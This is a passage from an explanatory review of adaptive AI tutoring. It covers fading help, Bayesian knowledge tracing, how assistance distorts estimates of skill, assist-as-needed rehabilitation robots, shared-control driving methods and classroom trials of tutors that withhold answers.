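People had to think harder with CoMeT than with the unrestricted assistant, and about as hard as with the question-only tutor. They still delegated to CoMeT as often as to the assistant. CoMeT frustrated them more than the assistant did and less than the question-only tutor, but when they had to name the most frustrating of the three, equal numbers chose CoMeT and the question-only tutor.

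Hou and colleagues emphasise that CoMeT gave the full answer in only one session in sixteen, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor, but for these two tutors they counted only sessions in which the safety provision took effect. CoMeT could also give answers in the ordinary way, by conceding one decision at a time and then writing the program. It wrote about as many complete programs in the chat as the unrestricted assistant did. The one-in-sixteen figure therefore shows that people seldom reached the point of giving up, not that they seldom got a complete program.

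The study also did not measure learning, since nobody took a test without a tutor. The researchers analysed only people who had completed every task. People said they understood their solutions better after using CoMeT than after using the question-only tutor, but students in the Turkish trial misjudged how much they learned from AI. People with CoMeT also had more failed runs than those with the unrestricted assistant. This gave them more errors to learn from, but only a later test without help could show whether they learned more.

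### Which replies make it safe to reduce help

A human tutor following the contingent shift rule can usually tell whether the learner has succeeded. CoMeT often had less information, because people did not always answer its questions. They resolved the difficulty in their next message only 37% of the time after the first prompt and 22% after the third. The later prompts were not necessarily worse, since the people still stuck by then may have been the ones who found the decision hardest.

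To judge whether someone had used its help, CoMeT first checked their messages and work for expected patterns. If that was inconclusive, the language model gave a one-word judgement, and if that was unclear too, CoMeT counted a long enough message as success.

CoMeT reduced its help 551 times, and the researchers classified 515 of these occasions by what the learner had just written. Only 282 followed an answer to its question. Most of the others followed a pasted plan or program. The researchers then checked how many of the decisions still open at that point CoMeT later had to make for the learner:

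| What the learner had just done | Open decisions | Share CoMeT later made for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Explained a decision | 669 | 30.3% |
| Pasted a plan or program | 332 | 25.9% |
| Said they were fine or had finished | 49 | 20.4% |
| Asked CoMeT to do it, or pushed back | 86 | 33.7% |
| Wrote about a different decision | 20 | 65.0% |
| Wrote about the interface | 51 | 54.9% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that it is safe to reduce help when a reply addresses the right decision, regardless of how much it says. A detailed explanation was no better than a pasted program as a sign that help could be reduced. When remarks about the interface are excluded, CoMeT later made 28.8% of the open decisions after on-target replies and 40.3% after off-target ones.

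This conclusion is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. The off-target replies involved 72 open decisions, including the 20 in the row about a different decision. CoMeT later made 13 of those 20. Without those 20, the rate after off-target replies would be about 31%, close to the rate after on-target replies. The result therefore depends mostly on a few cases in which people wrote something substantial about the wrong decision.

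"Safe" here also means only that CoMeT did not later have to make the decision itself. The learner may still have been unable to make it alone. Someone who says "it's fine" and stops asking for help may never cause CoMeT to make the decision, even if she understands nothing. This could be why such short replies had the lowest rate in the table.

Even so, the findings show a weakness in CoMeT's test for success. Suppose it asks the analyst whether customers without orders should appear in her results. If she replies with a careful paragraph about date formats, CoMeT could reduce its help because her message is long, even though she hasn't addressed the question. If she pastes a query that includes those customers, she has dealt with the decision without writing an explanation.

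### From one conversation to several months

CoMeT's help fades within a task, but it keeps no memory of the learner, so it can't adjust its help over months. This also means it can't act on an outdated record of her skill. However, a learner who has needed a worked comparison with every previous query would still have to go through the lighter prompts each time. A tutor with a memory could start at the level of help that had worked before, but it might keep starting there after she had improved. To avoid this, it could sometimes start with less help and return to the old level only if she failed.

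Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, discuss the difficulty of fading support over longer periods. Generative AI adapts its answers throughout a conversation, so much of its support is implicit, and it is hard to judge when and how to withdraw that support. They recommend that AI tutors distinguish completing a task from lasting mastery, and reduce help only as mastery grows. The advice is reasonable, but the paper discusses teaching principles and does not test a way to make that distinction.

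*Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing*, a nine-week study of AI coaching for people writing in a second language, distinguishes fading from maintenance, which is what learners can still do once support is unavailable. The study compared different kinds of prompts but did not vary how quickly support faded. An experiment on fading would need to give people the same support, withdraw it at different speeds, and test them without it some weeks later.

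## Telling whether a person has grown

A tutor that gradually withdraws its help over months needs a lasting estimate of what the learner can do. Many tutoring programs get this estimate from knowledge tracing, which calculates after each answer the probability that a student has mastered a skill.

Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, described how this worked in a tutor for Lisp and other programming languages. The tutor divided programming into small rules and assumed that a student had either learned each rule or not. It kept a probability for every rule and revised it each time the student had a chance to use that rule. The method, now known as Bayesian knowledge tracing, needs four numbers. Suppose the analyst takes an SQL course with a tutor of this kind, and one of the skills is combining two tables:

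| Number | What it means | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Chance that she had the skill before the first exercise | 0.3 |
| Learning rate | Chance that she picks it up during an exercise, if she didn't have it already | 0.1 |
| Guess | Chance of a correct answer if she lacks the skill | 0.2 |
| Slip | Chance of a wrong answer if she has the skill | 0.1 |

She gets the first exercise right. Either she had the skill and didn't slip, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, or she lacked it and got the answer right anyway, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The chance that she had the skill is therefore 0.27 out of 0.41, or about 0.66. The tutor then adds the chance that she learned it during the exercise, which brings the estimate to 0.69. Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, give the general formulas. With p as the current estimate and q as the revised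 one:

after a correct answer: q = p(1 − slip) / [p(1 − slip) + (1 − p) × guess]

after a wrong answer: q = p × slip / [p × slip + (1 − p)(1 − guess)]

next estimate = q + (1 − q) × learning rate

A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.15. Three correct answers in a row would raise it to 0.98. Corbett and Anderson's tutor counted a rule as mastered at 0.95 and gave students extra exercises until they reached that level on every rule in the section.

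They tested the method on 25 students, who completed 40 required exercises and an average of 23 extra ones. The model predicted fairly well which steps students would get right (a correlation of 0.71). But students who needed more exercises to reach mastery did worse on a later quiz, even though the tutor had judged that everyone had mastered the same rules. One possible reason is that the tutor used the same four numbers for all students, so it may have overestimated the slower ones. Students may also have learned something narrower than the tutor assumed. In Lisp, for example, they could handle simple lists using their everyday idea of a list, but this helped little with the nested lists that came later.

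Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, asked whether a mastery threshold of 0.95 is high enough. They used records from Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in seven African countries use through WhatsApp. Students who finished a lesson with a mastery estimate of at least 0.98 got 83% of the next lesson's questions right, compared with 69% for those between 0.95 and 0.98. The gap shrank to about 4 percentage points after the researchers allowed for differences between students and between problems. But a stricter threshold makes some students practise what they already know, which can take up as much as 58% of practice in a badly tuned system. Newer methods predict students' answers better, but Zhang and colleagues note that many programs still use Bayesian knowledge tracing because teachers can understand its estimates.

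The standard model assumes that students never forget a skill they have learned. A wrong answer can lower the estimate, but only by making it less likely that the student ever learned the skill. A year without practice doesn't lower it. Badrinath and colleagues describe versions that add a chance of forgetting. In one study they cite, students answered less accurately the longer they had been away, and forgetting explained this better than a higher rate of slips. A tutor would need such a version for the analyst if she learned to combine tables in spring and then left all her queries to an assistant until autumn.

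### How help contaminates the evidence

Now suppose the analyst has help during the exercise that raises her chance of answering correctly without the skill from 0.2 to 0.8. A correct answer then lifts the estimate from 0.3 to only 0.39, instead of 0.69.

The difference comes from the ratio of (1 − slip) to guess. A correct answer multiplies the odds that she already had the skill by this ratio, which is 4.5 without help and 1.125 with help. Assisted success is such poor evidence of skill that she would have to succeed about thirteen times with help to provide as much evidence as one success without help.

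With help, she would need 14 correct answers in a row to reach 0.95, and even that is a lenient standard. If the help were so good that she got 90% of exercises right whether or not she had the skill, her answers would carry no information about whether she had it. The estimate would still pass 0.95 after 26 exercises, only because the model includes a 10% chance of learning from each one. If she is pasting in finished queries, the true chance may be close to zero.

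The error is much larger if the tutor doesn't account for the help. If its guess rate is still set to 0.2 while she pastes in a chatbot's answers, three of those answers will raise its estimate to 0.98, when the correct calculation gives 0.56. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 would not prevent this.

A tutor at least has a record of the hints it gave. But *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (Maniktala, Chi and Barnes, 2022) reports that most early work on knowledge tracing either ignored hints or counted them as wrong answers. Ignoring hints gives students too much credit, while counting them as errors gives too little to a student who only wanted to check. Beck and colleagues avoided both problems by separately estimating how much help improved the current answer and how much it taught the student. In related work that the paper cites,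 the estimated probability that a student already knew something was about half as high when she had help.

Help from outside the tutor is harder to allow for. *Beyond Response Scoring* (2026) describes a program that estimates the probability that a student used AI to write a short mathematics answer. A tutor could use this probability to adjust the guess rate. If there were an even chance that the analyst had help, the guess rate would be 0.5, and a correct answer would raise the estimate to 0.49. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that AI detectors are too unreliable and unfair to base measurements on. They would probably do especially badly with SQL, because a short correct query looks much the same whoever wrote it.

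### Practice scores that mislead

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, the logic-puzzle experiment mentioned earlier, measured how misleading assisted performance can be. In each puzzle, people had two attempts to put six objects in order using five clues, and then saw the solution. They could also learn to use marks on some objects that hinted at those objects' positions.

The 124 participants, all American graduates, first solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes. In the 20-minute second phase, 42 still had no help, while the others could exchange points for it. Each request revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object and deducted 0.1 points for 43 people and 0.18 points for the other 39. A solved puzzle earned one point. The researchers called the help AI, but it was a simulation that was always right. In the third phase, everyone worked alone again.

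People offered cheap help requested it 6.7 times on average, compared with 3.3 times for those offered expensive help. Between the first and third phases, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. We would expect this order if help displaces practice, but the evidence is weak because the differences in requests and in improvement passed only a lenient statistical test. The clearest difference was in speed in the third phase, when all three groups were equally accurate but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those offered none and 87 for those offered expensive help.

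The researchers also used everyone's second-phase scores to predict their third-phase scores. On average, the predictions were 0.22 objects per minute too high for people who had used help and 0.15 too low for those who had not. The errors went in opposite directions partly because a single formula fitted to everyone is right on average, so the gap between the groups matters more than either error. That gap was 0.37, about a tenth of a typical score. A tutor that treated all practice scores alike would have overrated the people who used help by roughly that much compared with the rest.

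To estimate how much each person had improved, the researchers used a latent ability model, in which nobody observes ability directly. It assumes that more able people tend to be both more accurate and faster, and infers ability from the two together. In standardised units, the average estimates were:

ability afterwards = ability before + change

change = 0.67 − 0.53 × (ability before) + 0.125 × (solo share) + individual variation

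Solo share is the fraction of a person's time on a puzzle spent before first asking for help, or 100% if they never asked. People who began with less ability improved more, and so did people with a higher solo share. An extra minute of solo work in the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. The number of help requests had no detectable relationship with improvement once the model controlled for initial ability.

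This suggests that a tutor should look at how long someone tries before asking for help, as well as how often they ask. But the confidence interval for solo share only just excludes zero, and it includes zero once the model adds the price of help. The study also did not control how long people worked alone, so those who persisted may have been more determined learners anyway.

### Unassisted probes and the content of questions

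The most direct way to find out what someone can do alone is to occasionally give them a task without help (an unassisted probe). In the example above, one probe would raise the tutor's estimate from 0.3 to 0.66 if the analyst succeeded or lower it to 0.05 if she failed, before the tutor adds any chance of learning. An occasional probe could therefore provide more evidence than weeks of assisted work.

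The random questions that Rismanchian and colleagues used to measure learning in ALEKS are a good model. They make up one in every 30 questions, and the program assigns them regardless of its estimate of what the student has mastered. Testing only the skills with uncertain estimates would leave errors in the other estimates undetected. But these questions measured what students could do without help only in supervised tests, where students couldn't have AI answer them.

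A probe also measures whether someone is willing to try. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, some people skipped problems soon after losing their assistant, which a tutor could easily have mistaken for a lack of skill. A tutor should therefore treat a blank answer differently from a wrong answer that took ten minutes of work.

A learner's questions may be informative when a probe would be too disruptive. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) distinguishes requests that hand the mental work to the assistant from those that keep the learner involved in it. If the analyst asks for a query that counts customers by region, she reveals almost nothing about her skill. If she pastes in a draft and asks why it counts some customers twice, she has probably written a query, run it and noticed that the total was wrong. The draft is better evidence than the question, though, because she could ask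 the same question about a query that another AI had written.

### Predicting when a student needs help

A tutor can also examine how someone works on a problem. Maniktala and colleagues did this in Deep Thought, a program in which university students practise logical proofs. A valid step may not help to complete a proof, so the program used earlier students' records to judge whether each step led towards a short proof. It also timed each step. It classed a student as needing help if she spent a long time on an unhelpful step, or took several unhelpful steps quickly in a row. A single quick unhelpful step didn't count, because students can learn from guessing and checking.

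Before each step, a program called the HelpNeed predictor estimated whether the student was about to have this kind of difficulty. If it predicted that she was, Deep Thought suggested a statement she could prove next, but left her to work out how.

The first version of the predictor stopped offering help to some students who still needed it, because using its hints had made their proofs look more expert. Maniktala and colleagues then halved the credit for any step that used a hint, since the hint supplied about half of the step. For example, if a hinted step raised a proof's quality score from 81 to 87, the new predictor counted the score as 84. On the same students, the old version missed a need for help in 11.5% of cases and the new one in 7.1%.

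The researchers then tried the new predictor in a university course. Half the students, chosen at random, received its hints during training. The others received hints only on request. Of the 84 students who started, the analysis covered 73:

| Measure | With predicted hints | Hints only on request |
|---|---|---|
| Time in training | 64 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Training steps classed as needing help | 25 | 43 |
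| Rules applied correctly in the final test | 76% | 71% |
| Total length of proofs in the final test | 39 statements | 44 statements |
| Time in the final test | 31 minutes | 30 minutes |

The difference in proof length narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The final test is better evidence of learning than the training results, which hints improve directly. The test suggests that students with predicted hints learned slightly more in much less time.

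These students received 37 hints on average, compared with 9 in the other group, so the trial can't separate the benefit of good timing from that of more hints. An earlier study by the same researchers suggested that hints at random times can do harm, which is some reason to credit the timing. The students with predicted hints also showed signs of dependence. Of the hints they requested, 39% were for the last line of the proof, while nobody in the other group received such a hint. In *Does Knowing When Help Is Needed Improve Subgoal Hint Performance*, Alam, Maniktala and colleagues (2024) later combined predictions of this kind with hints that suggested an intermediate goal. Students who started with low proficiency then needed fewer steps in the final test than similar students without the predictions and goals.

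The HelpNeed predictor estimates whether a student will struggle with the next step, not whether she has permanently mastered a skill. But other tutors could also give partial credit for assisted work, even if half credit is the wrong amount for the kind of help they give.

### Using a student's history to choose the next problem

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of personalized practice problems mentioned earlier, which used students' histories to promote learning. The trial ran in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, and the analysis covered 770 students. All of them had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until they had made a real effort. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, and a program chose the difficulty of each problem for the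 other half.

Ordinary knowledge tracing would have worked badly here. Beginners rarely write a correct program at the first attempt, often because of a typing error, so counting only right and wrong first answers would make it look as if nobody had learned anything. Instead, Chung and colleagues used a language model to count each student's serious attempts, ignoring edits that changed only the layout, and to rate the quality of their conversations with the chatbot.

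From this evidence, the program estimated each student's starting level, the highest level she could reach and how fast she was learning. It kept many possible combinations of these estimates and adjusted their probabilities as evidence arrived. To choose a problem, it simulated many sequences of future problems, found the one that should leave her most skilled, and gave her the first problem in that sequence. After she solved it, the program repeated the process.

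On a final exam with no digital devices, the group with personalized problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the other group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with personalized problems would outscore about 56% of the other group. Personalization raised scores by 0.215 standard deviations among students new to Python, but by almost nothing among those with experience. Chung and colleagues equate the overall gain with six to nine months of schooling, though Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The students had also volunteered for the course, and many were highly motivated.

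Both groups solved about the same number of problems. But according to The Hechinger Report, students with personalized problems practised for about an hour per module, at least twice as long as the others. Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to this extra time and effort, though they caution that the link may not be causal. The trial also didn't compare their program with one that used only right and wrong answers. It therefore shows that choosing problems from a student's history can help her learn, but not how much the conversations and edits contributed. The evidence that those help comes mainly from simulations.

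Students with personalized problems also had better conversations with the chatbot, even though everyone used the same one. The quality of a student's questions must therefore depend partly on the problem she is working on. A tutor that took poor questions as a sign of low ability could misjudge a student whose problem was too hard or too easy.

### What a general assistant can observe

The analyst's assistant has much less information than any of these tutors. Corbett and Anderson's program set the exercises, marked every answer and had a record of which of 35 rules each step required. The assistant doesn't choose the analyst's tasks or have a list of the skills she needs. She runs her queries somewhere else, so it may get no feedback on whether they were right. Her thanks would show only that she was satisfied. Even CoMeT, which used questions about specific decisions in a known task, often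 couldn't determine whether people had understood.

Her requests are also spread over many tasks. In one week, she might ask for two queries, a letter and a holiday plan, which together give very little evidence about any one skill. A tutor's designers can estimate guess and slip rates from the records of earlier students, but nobody has comparable records for assistants. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* found no study of general-purpose assistants that linked people's conversations to their later unassisted skill on a meaningful scale.

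As she improves, the assistant may see even less of her skill, because she will stop asking about queries she can write herself and ask only about the harder ones. Her log could then show a steady series of problems she can't solve and none of the queries that would show her progress. If she stops asking about SQL altogether, she may have mastered it, switched to another assistant or moved to a job that doesn't need it.

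The assistant could still use some of the tutors' methods. It could give little weight to the success of queries it wrote itself, and more to drafts she wrote before asking for help. It could occasionally suggest a query for her to try alone. It would learn more if it could also see the program in which she runs her queries, but she may reasonably refuse. Talebirad and colleagues point out that users largely control what a personal AI system can observe, and may withdraw access if they find it unhelpful or intrusive.

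### Other explanations for a change

Even clear evidence that the analyst is behaving differently doesn't establish that she has become more skilled. At least three other changes can look similar:

| What has changed | What the assistant might see | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Her skill | She brings her own drafts and asks about details | She writes a new query of similar difficulty alone |
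| Her goal | She asks for explanations instead of finished queries | She says what she wants, but does no better on a probe |
| Her task | Her drafts suddenly contain fewer errors | The improvement disappears on queries as hard as the old ones |
| The person at the keyboard | Expert queries appear overnight | She says that a colleague was using her account |

A new goal often comes before a new skill. When the analyst starts asking for explanations, she wants to learn but may still be a beginner. An assistant that took her requests as a sign of growth might withdraw its help when she needs it most. Goals can also change without any new decision to learn. Talebirad and colleagues cite a study of people who used a chatbot for several weeks. The support they wanted shifted from suggestions of things to do towards planning, tracking and reflection. They may have outgrown the suggestions, or just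 wanted something else.

A change in someone's tasks can make their progress look larger or smaller than it is. If a company tidies up its database, an employee who queries it will make fewer mistakes without having learned anything. If she is promoted and has to write harder queries, she may ask for more help than before even though she has become more skilled. The assistant should therefore compare her work only with earlier work of similar difficulty.

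Knowledge tracing assumes that all the answers come from one person. If a colleague uses the analyst's account to write three correct queries, the estimate in the earlier example will rise to 0.98. The analyst's own next two mistakes would bring it back down to 0.55, but a tutor that stops testing a skill after mastery might never correct the estimate. A sudden improvement in many unrelated skills is a reason to suspect that someone else is using the account, though the analyst may also be remembering things she learned years ago.

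The assistant could ask her who wrote a query and whether she is trying to learn, and she would have little reason to mislead it. Asking how much she has learned would be less useful, because students in the Turkish trial misjudged their own learning. The assistant would still need to see some of her unassisted work.

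## Helping with the task while leaving room to learn

A tutor can let a student get a practice problem wrong because nobody needs the answer, but the analyst's manager needs Friday's figures. If her assistant holds back to let her practise and she counts every customer twice, the company may act on the wrong total. Outside a classroom, help should therefore get the task done well enough today and leave the person better able to do it herself later.

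Engineers have the same two aims when they build machines that share physical control with a person. A robot that supports a patient's leg should keep her walking safely without doing the walking for her. The engineers' rules for reducing help are unusually exact, partly because sensors can measure many times a second how far a leg or a car has strayed from its path.

### Robots that relax their help

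Rehabilitation robots help people move an arm or leg after a stroke or spinal cord injury. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, describe how such robots can help too much. People with partial spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy when a fairly stiff robot guided their walking than when therapists helped them by hand. Stroke patients used less force themselves when a robot could take over lifting their arm. They call this slacking and suggest that it could reduce recovery. But patients also need some success to keep going. One asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?"

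Therapists try to give only as much help as the movement needs. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, turned this principle into a calculation. On each step, their robot picks the force that minimises

cost = error² + c × force²

The error is the distance between the walker's step height and the target, and c sets how heavily the robot's own force counts against it. Emken and colleagues combined this with a model of how people adapt to a force on the leg. In simplified form, the resulting rule is

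next help = f × current help + g × error

The forgetting factor, f, lies between 0 and 1. While the walker does well, the help shrinks by the same proportion on every step, and it grows again if she makes a large error. If f were 1, the help would stay at its current level while she did well, so she would never face a harder challenge.

The averages that Emken and colleagues measured in healthy walkers give an f of 0.40 and a g of about 0.78 newtons per centimetre. Suppose the robot starts with 10 newtons of help and ignores errors within the walker's normal variation:

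| Step | Error on the step before | Help with f = 0.40 | Help with f = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | Within normal variation | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | Within normal variation | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 8 cm too high | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| 5 | Within normal variation | 2.8 | 12.2 |
| 6 | Within normal variation | 1.1 | 11.0 |

(The full rule also has a term for how impaired the walker is.) With f at 0.40, one bad step brings the help back briefly. With f at 0.90, the robot gives more help at the end than at the start, although she made only one large error.

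The researchers tested the rule on ten healthy people walking on a treadmill. A robot simulated an impairment by pushing one leg upwards with a force of about 6% of the person's body weight, and it also helped the person counter that push. To find out whether people had learned to resist the push themselves, the researchers switched it off without warning, because anyone who had learned to expect it would briefly step wrongly.

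With help, people made much smaller errors at first. But in the original version the help never fell to zero, because the robot kept reacting to ordinary differences between steps. When the researchers made it ignore errors within three standard deviations of a person's usual step height, the help faded to zero for all ten people, and they learned to resist the push about as well as they had without help.

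The walkers had a forgetting factor too, since their muscular effort fell to about 0.76 of its previous level with each step when they made no errors. The researchers predicted that the robot would have to reduce its help faster than this, or the person would relax first and leave the work to the robot. When they tried a slower setting, an f of 0.90, with four people, the robot ended up cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and these people learned much less.

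These people were healthy and adapted within tens of steps, whereas rehabilitation takes months. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer found little clinical evidence on which way of controlling a robot works best. In two of the trials they review, people with long-standing effects of a stroke improved more when therapists helped them to walk than when a robot did. Engineers are still trying to reduce slacking, as in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation*. Emken and colleagues also accept that their help may slow learning. They suggest that if large errors are harmless, a robot might teach faster by making errors larger.

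The rule would be risky for the analyst's assistant, because it reduces help whenever the assistant detects no error. The robot measures every step, but the assistant may never detect that a query was wrong, so it could keep withdrawing help while she sent false totals to her manager. Emken and colleagues set c to 0.1 because it gave a reasonable balance in simulations, but the assistant would have to vary c with the stakes, since an error in a rough draft would harm the analyst far less than the same error in a report to investors.

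### Stepping in when a mistake would be costly

A helper could let people make minor mistakes and prevent serious ones. Bragg and Brunskill (2020), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, call help that also promotes learning "learning-compatible performance support". Their method, Stochastic Q Bumpers, greatly improved learning in several tasks, including a complex flight-control task, while still giving a lot of support.

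Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), who compared it with a method of their own in *Proximal State Nudging*, explain how it decides when to step in. Q stands for the total reward that a person can expect after taking a particular action. The program calculates

cost of the mistake = Q(expert's action) − Q(person's action)

If the cost is below a threshold, the person's action goes ahead. Above the threshold, the program may replace it with the expert's action, and is more likely to do so as the cost rises.

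By this rule, the assistant would let the analyst fix a misspelt table name herself, which would take her only a few seconds, but would probably step in before she sent out figures that counted customers twice.

To apply the method exactly, the assistant would need good estimates of what each possible action is worth, which are much easier to get for a simulated aircraft than for a company report. Srivastava and colleagues also note that people who share control with a machine may be unable to tell its corrections from their own actions. If the assistant silently fixed every double count, the analyst would not learn to notice the mistakes that matter most. It could tell her what it had changed, or warn her that the total looked wrong and let her correct it.

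### Steering people towards what they can learn

Srivastava and colleagues designed Proximal State Nudging to guide people into situations where they have something to learn, while keeping their performance acceptable. It builds on an earlier paper, *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), which describes a car that shifts its help to harder manoeuvres once the driver has mastered a skill such as steering.

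An ordinary way to share control is to blend the two sets of actions:

action = h × expert's action + (1 − h) × person's action

Here h is the level of help. If h is 0.8, the car mostly follows the expert program, so a driver may take a corner well and wrongly credit her own steering.

Proximal State Nudging adds an estimate of how much each situation could teach the person, called its learnability:

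learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

The program rescales this difference to lie between 0 and 1. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of things a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The difference is small on a straight road, where a driver does well with or without help, and in situations where she would crash either way. A tight corner that she can manage only with help has high learnability.

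The program then considers several short sequences of future actions and gives each one a score:

score = 0.5 × average learnability + 0.5 × reward

Suppose an easy route has a learnability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9, while a harder one has a learnability of 0.7 and a reward of 0.6. With equal weights, the easy route scores 0.55 and the harder one 0.65, so the program takes the first action on the harder route and plans again from there. If a designer cared more about performance and changed the weights to 0.2 for learnability and 0.8 for reward, the scores would be 0.76 and 0.62, and the program would choose the easy route.

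It also reduces help in the situations where the person has most to learn, so that she can see the effects of her own actions:

level of help = h × (1 − learnability)

With h at 0.8, the level of help is 0.72 where learnability is 0.1, but only 0.2 where it is 0.75.

This differs from fading because once a driver has mastered a corner, its learnability is low, and the formula raises the help there back towards its full level. She might then lose the skill through lack of practice. If she did, the gap between her assisted and unassisted driving would widen, and the program would reduce its help again, but only if it was still observing her drive without help.

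A more serious problem is that the formula measures how much help improves performance, which may differ from how much the person would learn. The two are likely to match when help is modest, because a task that is far too hard will go badly even with help. But an AI assistant that can write almost any query would improve the analyst's performance most on the queries furthest beyond her ability. The method would then withdraw help on the queries where she could make no progress alone. Measuring the improvement from a weaker kind of help would probably work better. If she can write a query with a hint but not without one, it is likely to be within her reach.

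### Results from a simulated spacecraft and a driving simulator

Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method on simulated students learning to land a spacecraft in the computer game LunarLander. They set h at 0.1 because more help did not improve assisted landings and made unassisted ones worse. They updated the learnability estimates every 30 attempts.

The students were programs that learn by trial and error, so they could not get bored, resent the help or give up. After 300 attempts, those trained with Proximal State Nudging landed better without help than those trained with any of the other methods, including Bragg and Brunskill's. They also landed better than students who had practised alone, and crashed far less often during training. With help, they did about as well as students trained with Bragg and Brunskill's method.

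The researchers then ran two studies with 60 people in a driving simulator. In each study, 10 people practised with Proximal State Nudging, 10 with ordinary blended control (h = 0.8) and 10 alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practising.

| | Racing | Parallel parking |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 2 laps | 4 attempts |
| Improvement compared with blended control | About five times as much in lap time | More than seven times as much from an unfamiliar starting angle |
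| Improvement compared with practising alone | More in smoothness and similarity to an expert, but less in lap time | More, with the strongest evidence from an unfamiliar angle |
| Collisions during practice | Less than half as many as people practising alone | Less than 60% as many as people practising alone, but more than with blended control |

Practising alone therefore produced the greatest improvement in lap time, though with more collisions. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people who practised alone may have concentrated on speed and neglected other aspects of good driving. That is plausible, but the researchers had told everyone to finish each lap as quickly as possible, so lap time measured the goal the drivers had been given. The comparison with an expert's driving may also have favoured Proximal State Nudging, which guided people along routes taken from expert drivers.

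The large ratios also warrant some caution, because people who practised with blended control improved little, and dividing another group's improvement by a small number gives a large ratio. With 10 people per group, one or two quick learners could also change an average considerably.

The studies did not test whether the method can follow a person's growth. In the simulation, the method kept updating its estimates of learnability, but for the human drivers, the researchers calculated the estimates in advance from other novices and kept them fixed during the one-hour session. The racing version did respond to a driver's position and speed. For example, it would guide a slow driver to take a tight turn wide and encourage a faster one to concentrate on what came after it. But if a driver mastered the turn halfway through the session, the program would still use the same estimate of the turn's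 learnability, as if her skill had not changed.

An hour may be too short for this to matter much, but over several months the estimates would become outdated. Srivastava and colleagues recommend longer studies and updating the estimates during use. They also suggest applying the method to programming, where an assistant could choose between suggesting a word, a line or a whole function. To update its estimates for the analyst, the assistant would need to compare her results with and without help on similar queries, so it would still have to test her without help.

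### Will people accept less help?

The drivers had to practise the way the researchers assigned. In ordinary life, people can ignore a tutor that gives too little help or use a different one.

Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers, much like GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other year groups had their usual lessons, which in most schools included other practice software without an AI tutor.

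Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per year in the Khanmigo groups than in the others. This average includes pupils who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. The estimated gain from a full year of participation in the second year was 0.14 standard deviations. The Khanmigo pupils also practised on Khan Academy for about 30 extra minutes a week, and their gains were similar to what would be expected from that practice without AI, based on earlier research.

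Khanmigo may have contributed little because pupils rarely talked to it. In the second year, 96% of pupils sent it at least one message, but the typical pupil sent none on two thirds of the days they practised. When they made a mistake in an exercise session, the typical pupil asked for help only 17% of the time. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

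The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it can't rule out some benefit from the tutor. Pupils may have used Khanmigo little because they wanted answers, but some may have preferred to work out their mistakes alone, and others may not have known what to ask. Whatever the reason, their low use shows that withholding answers is not enough to start a useful conversation.

In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor's chat window open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils sent messages. In a separate experiment with one class, they and their colleagues required some pupils to use an AI tutor after a mistake. The help made pupils more accurate on the next question, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

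*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in which younger children also made little use of an AI reading tutor. Almost half of those expected to use it independently never did, even though they had scheduled time for it. Those who used it tended to be stronger readers already. Adding a person to encourage the children raised use by one to four minutes a week but did not improve their reading scores.

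University students with deadlines may often want more help than a restricted tutor gives. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, followed 885 students through three programming tasks. The AI tutor explained concepts without writing code, but students could remove this restriction by pressing "See Solution".

Half of the students pressed the button at least once, and 14% did so on all three tasks. Hou and colleagues cite this result as evidence that learners leave a tutor that only asks questions. However, this tutor gave explanations, and the teachers had told students they were welcome to use the button. One task instructed students to ask the tutor to write the code, which it would refuse to do. The result shows that many students will take a solution when one is available and allowed.

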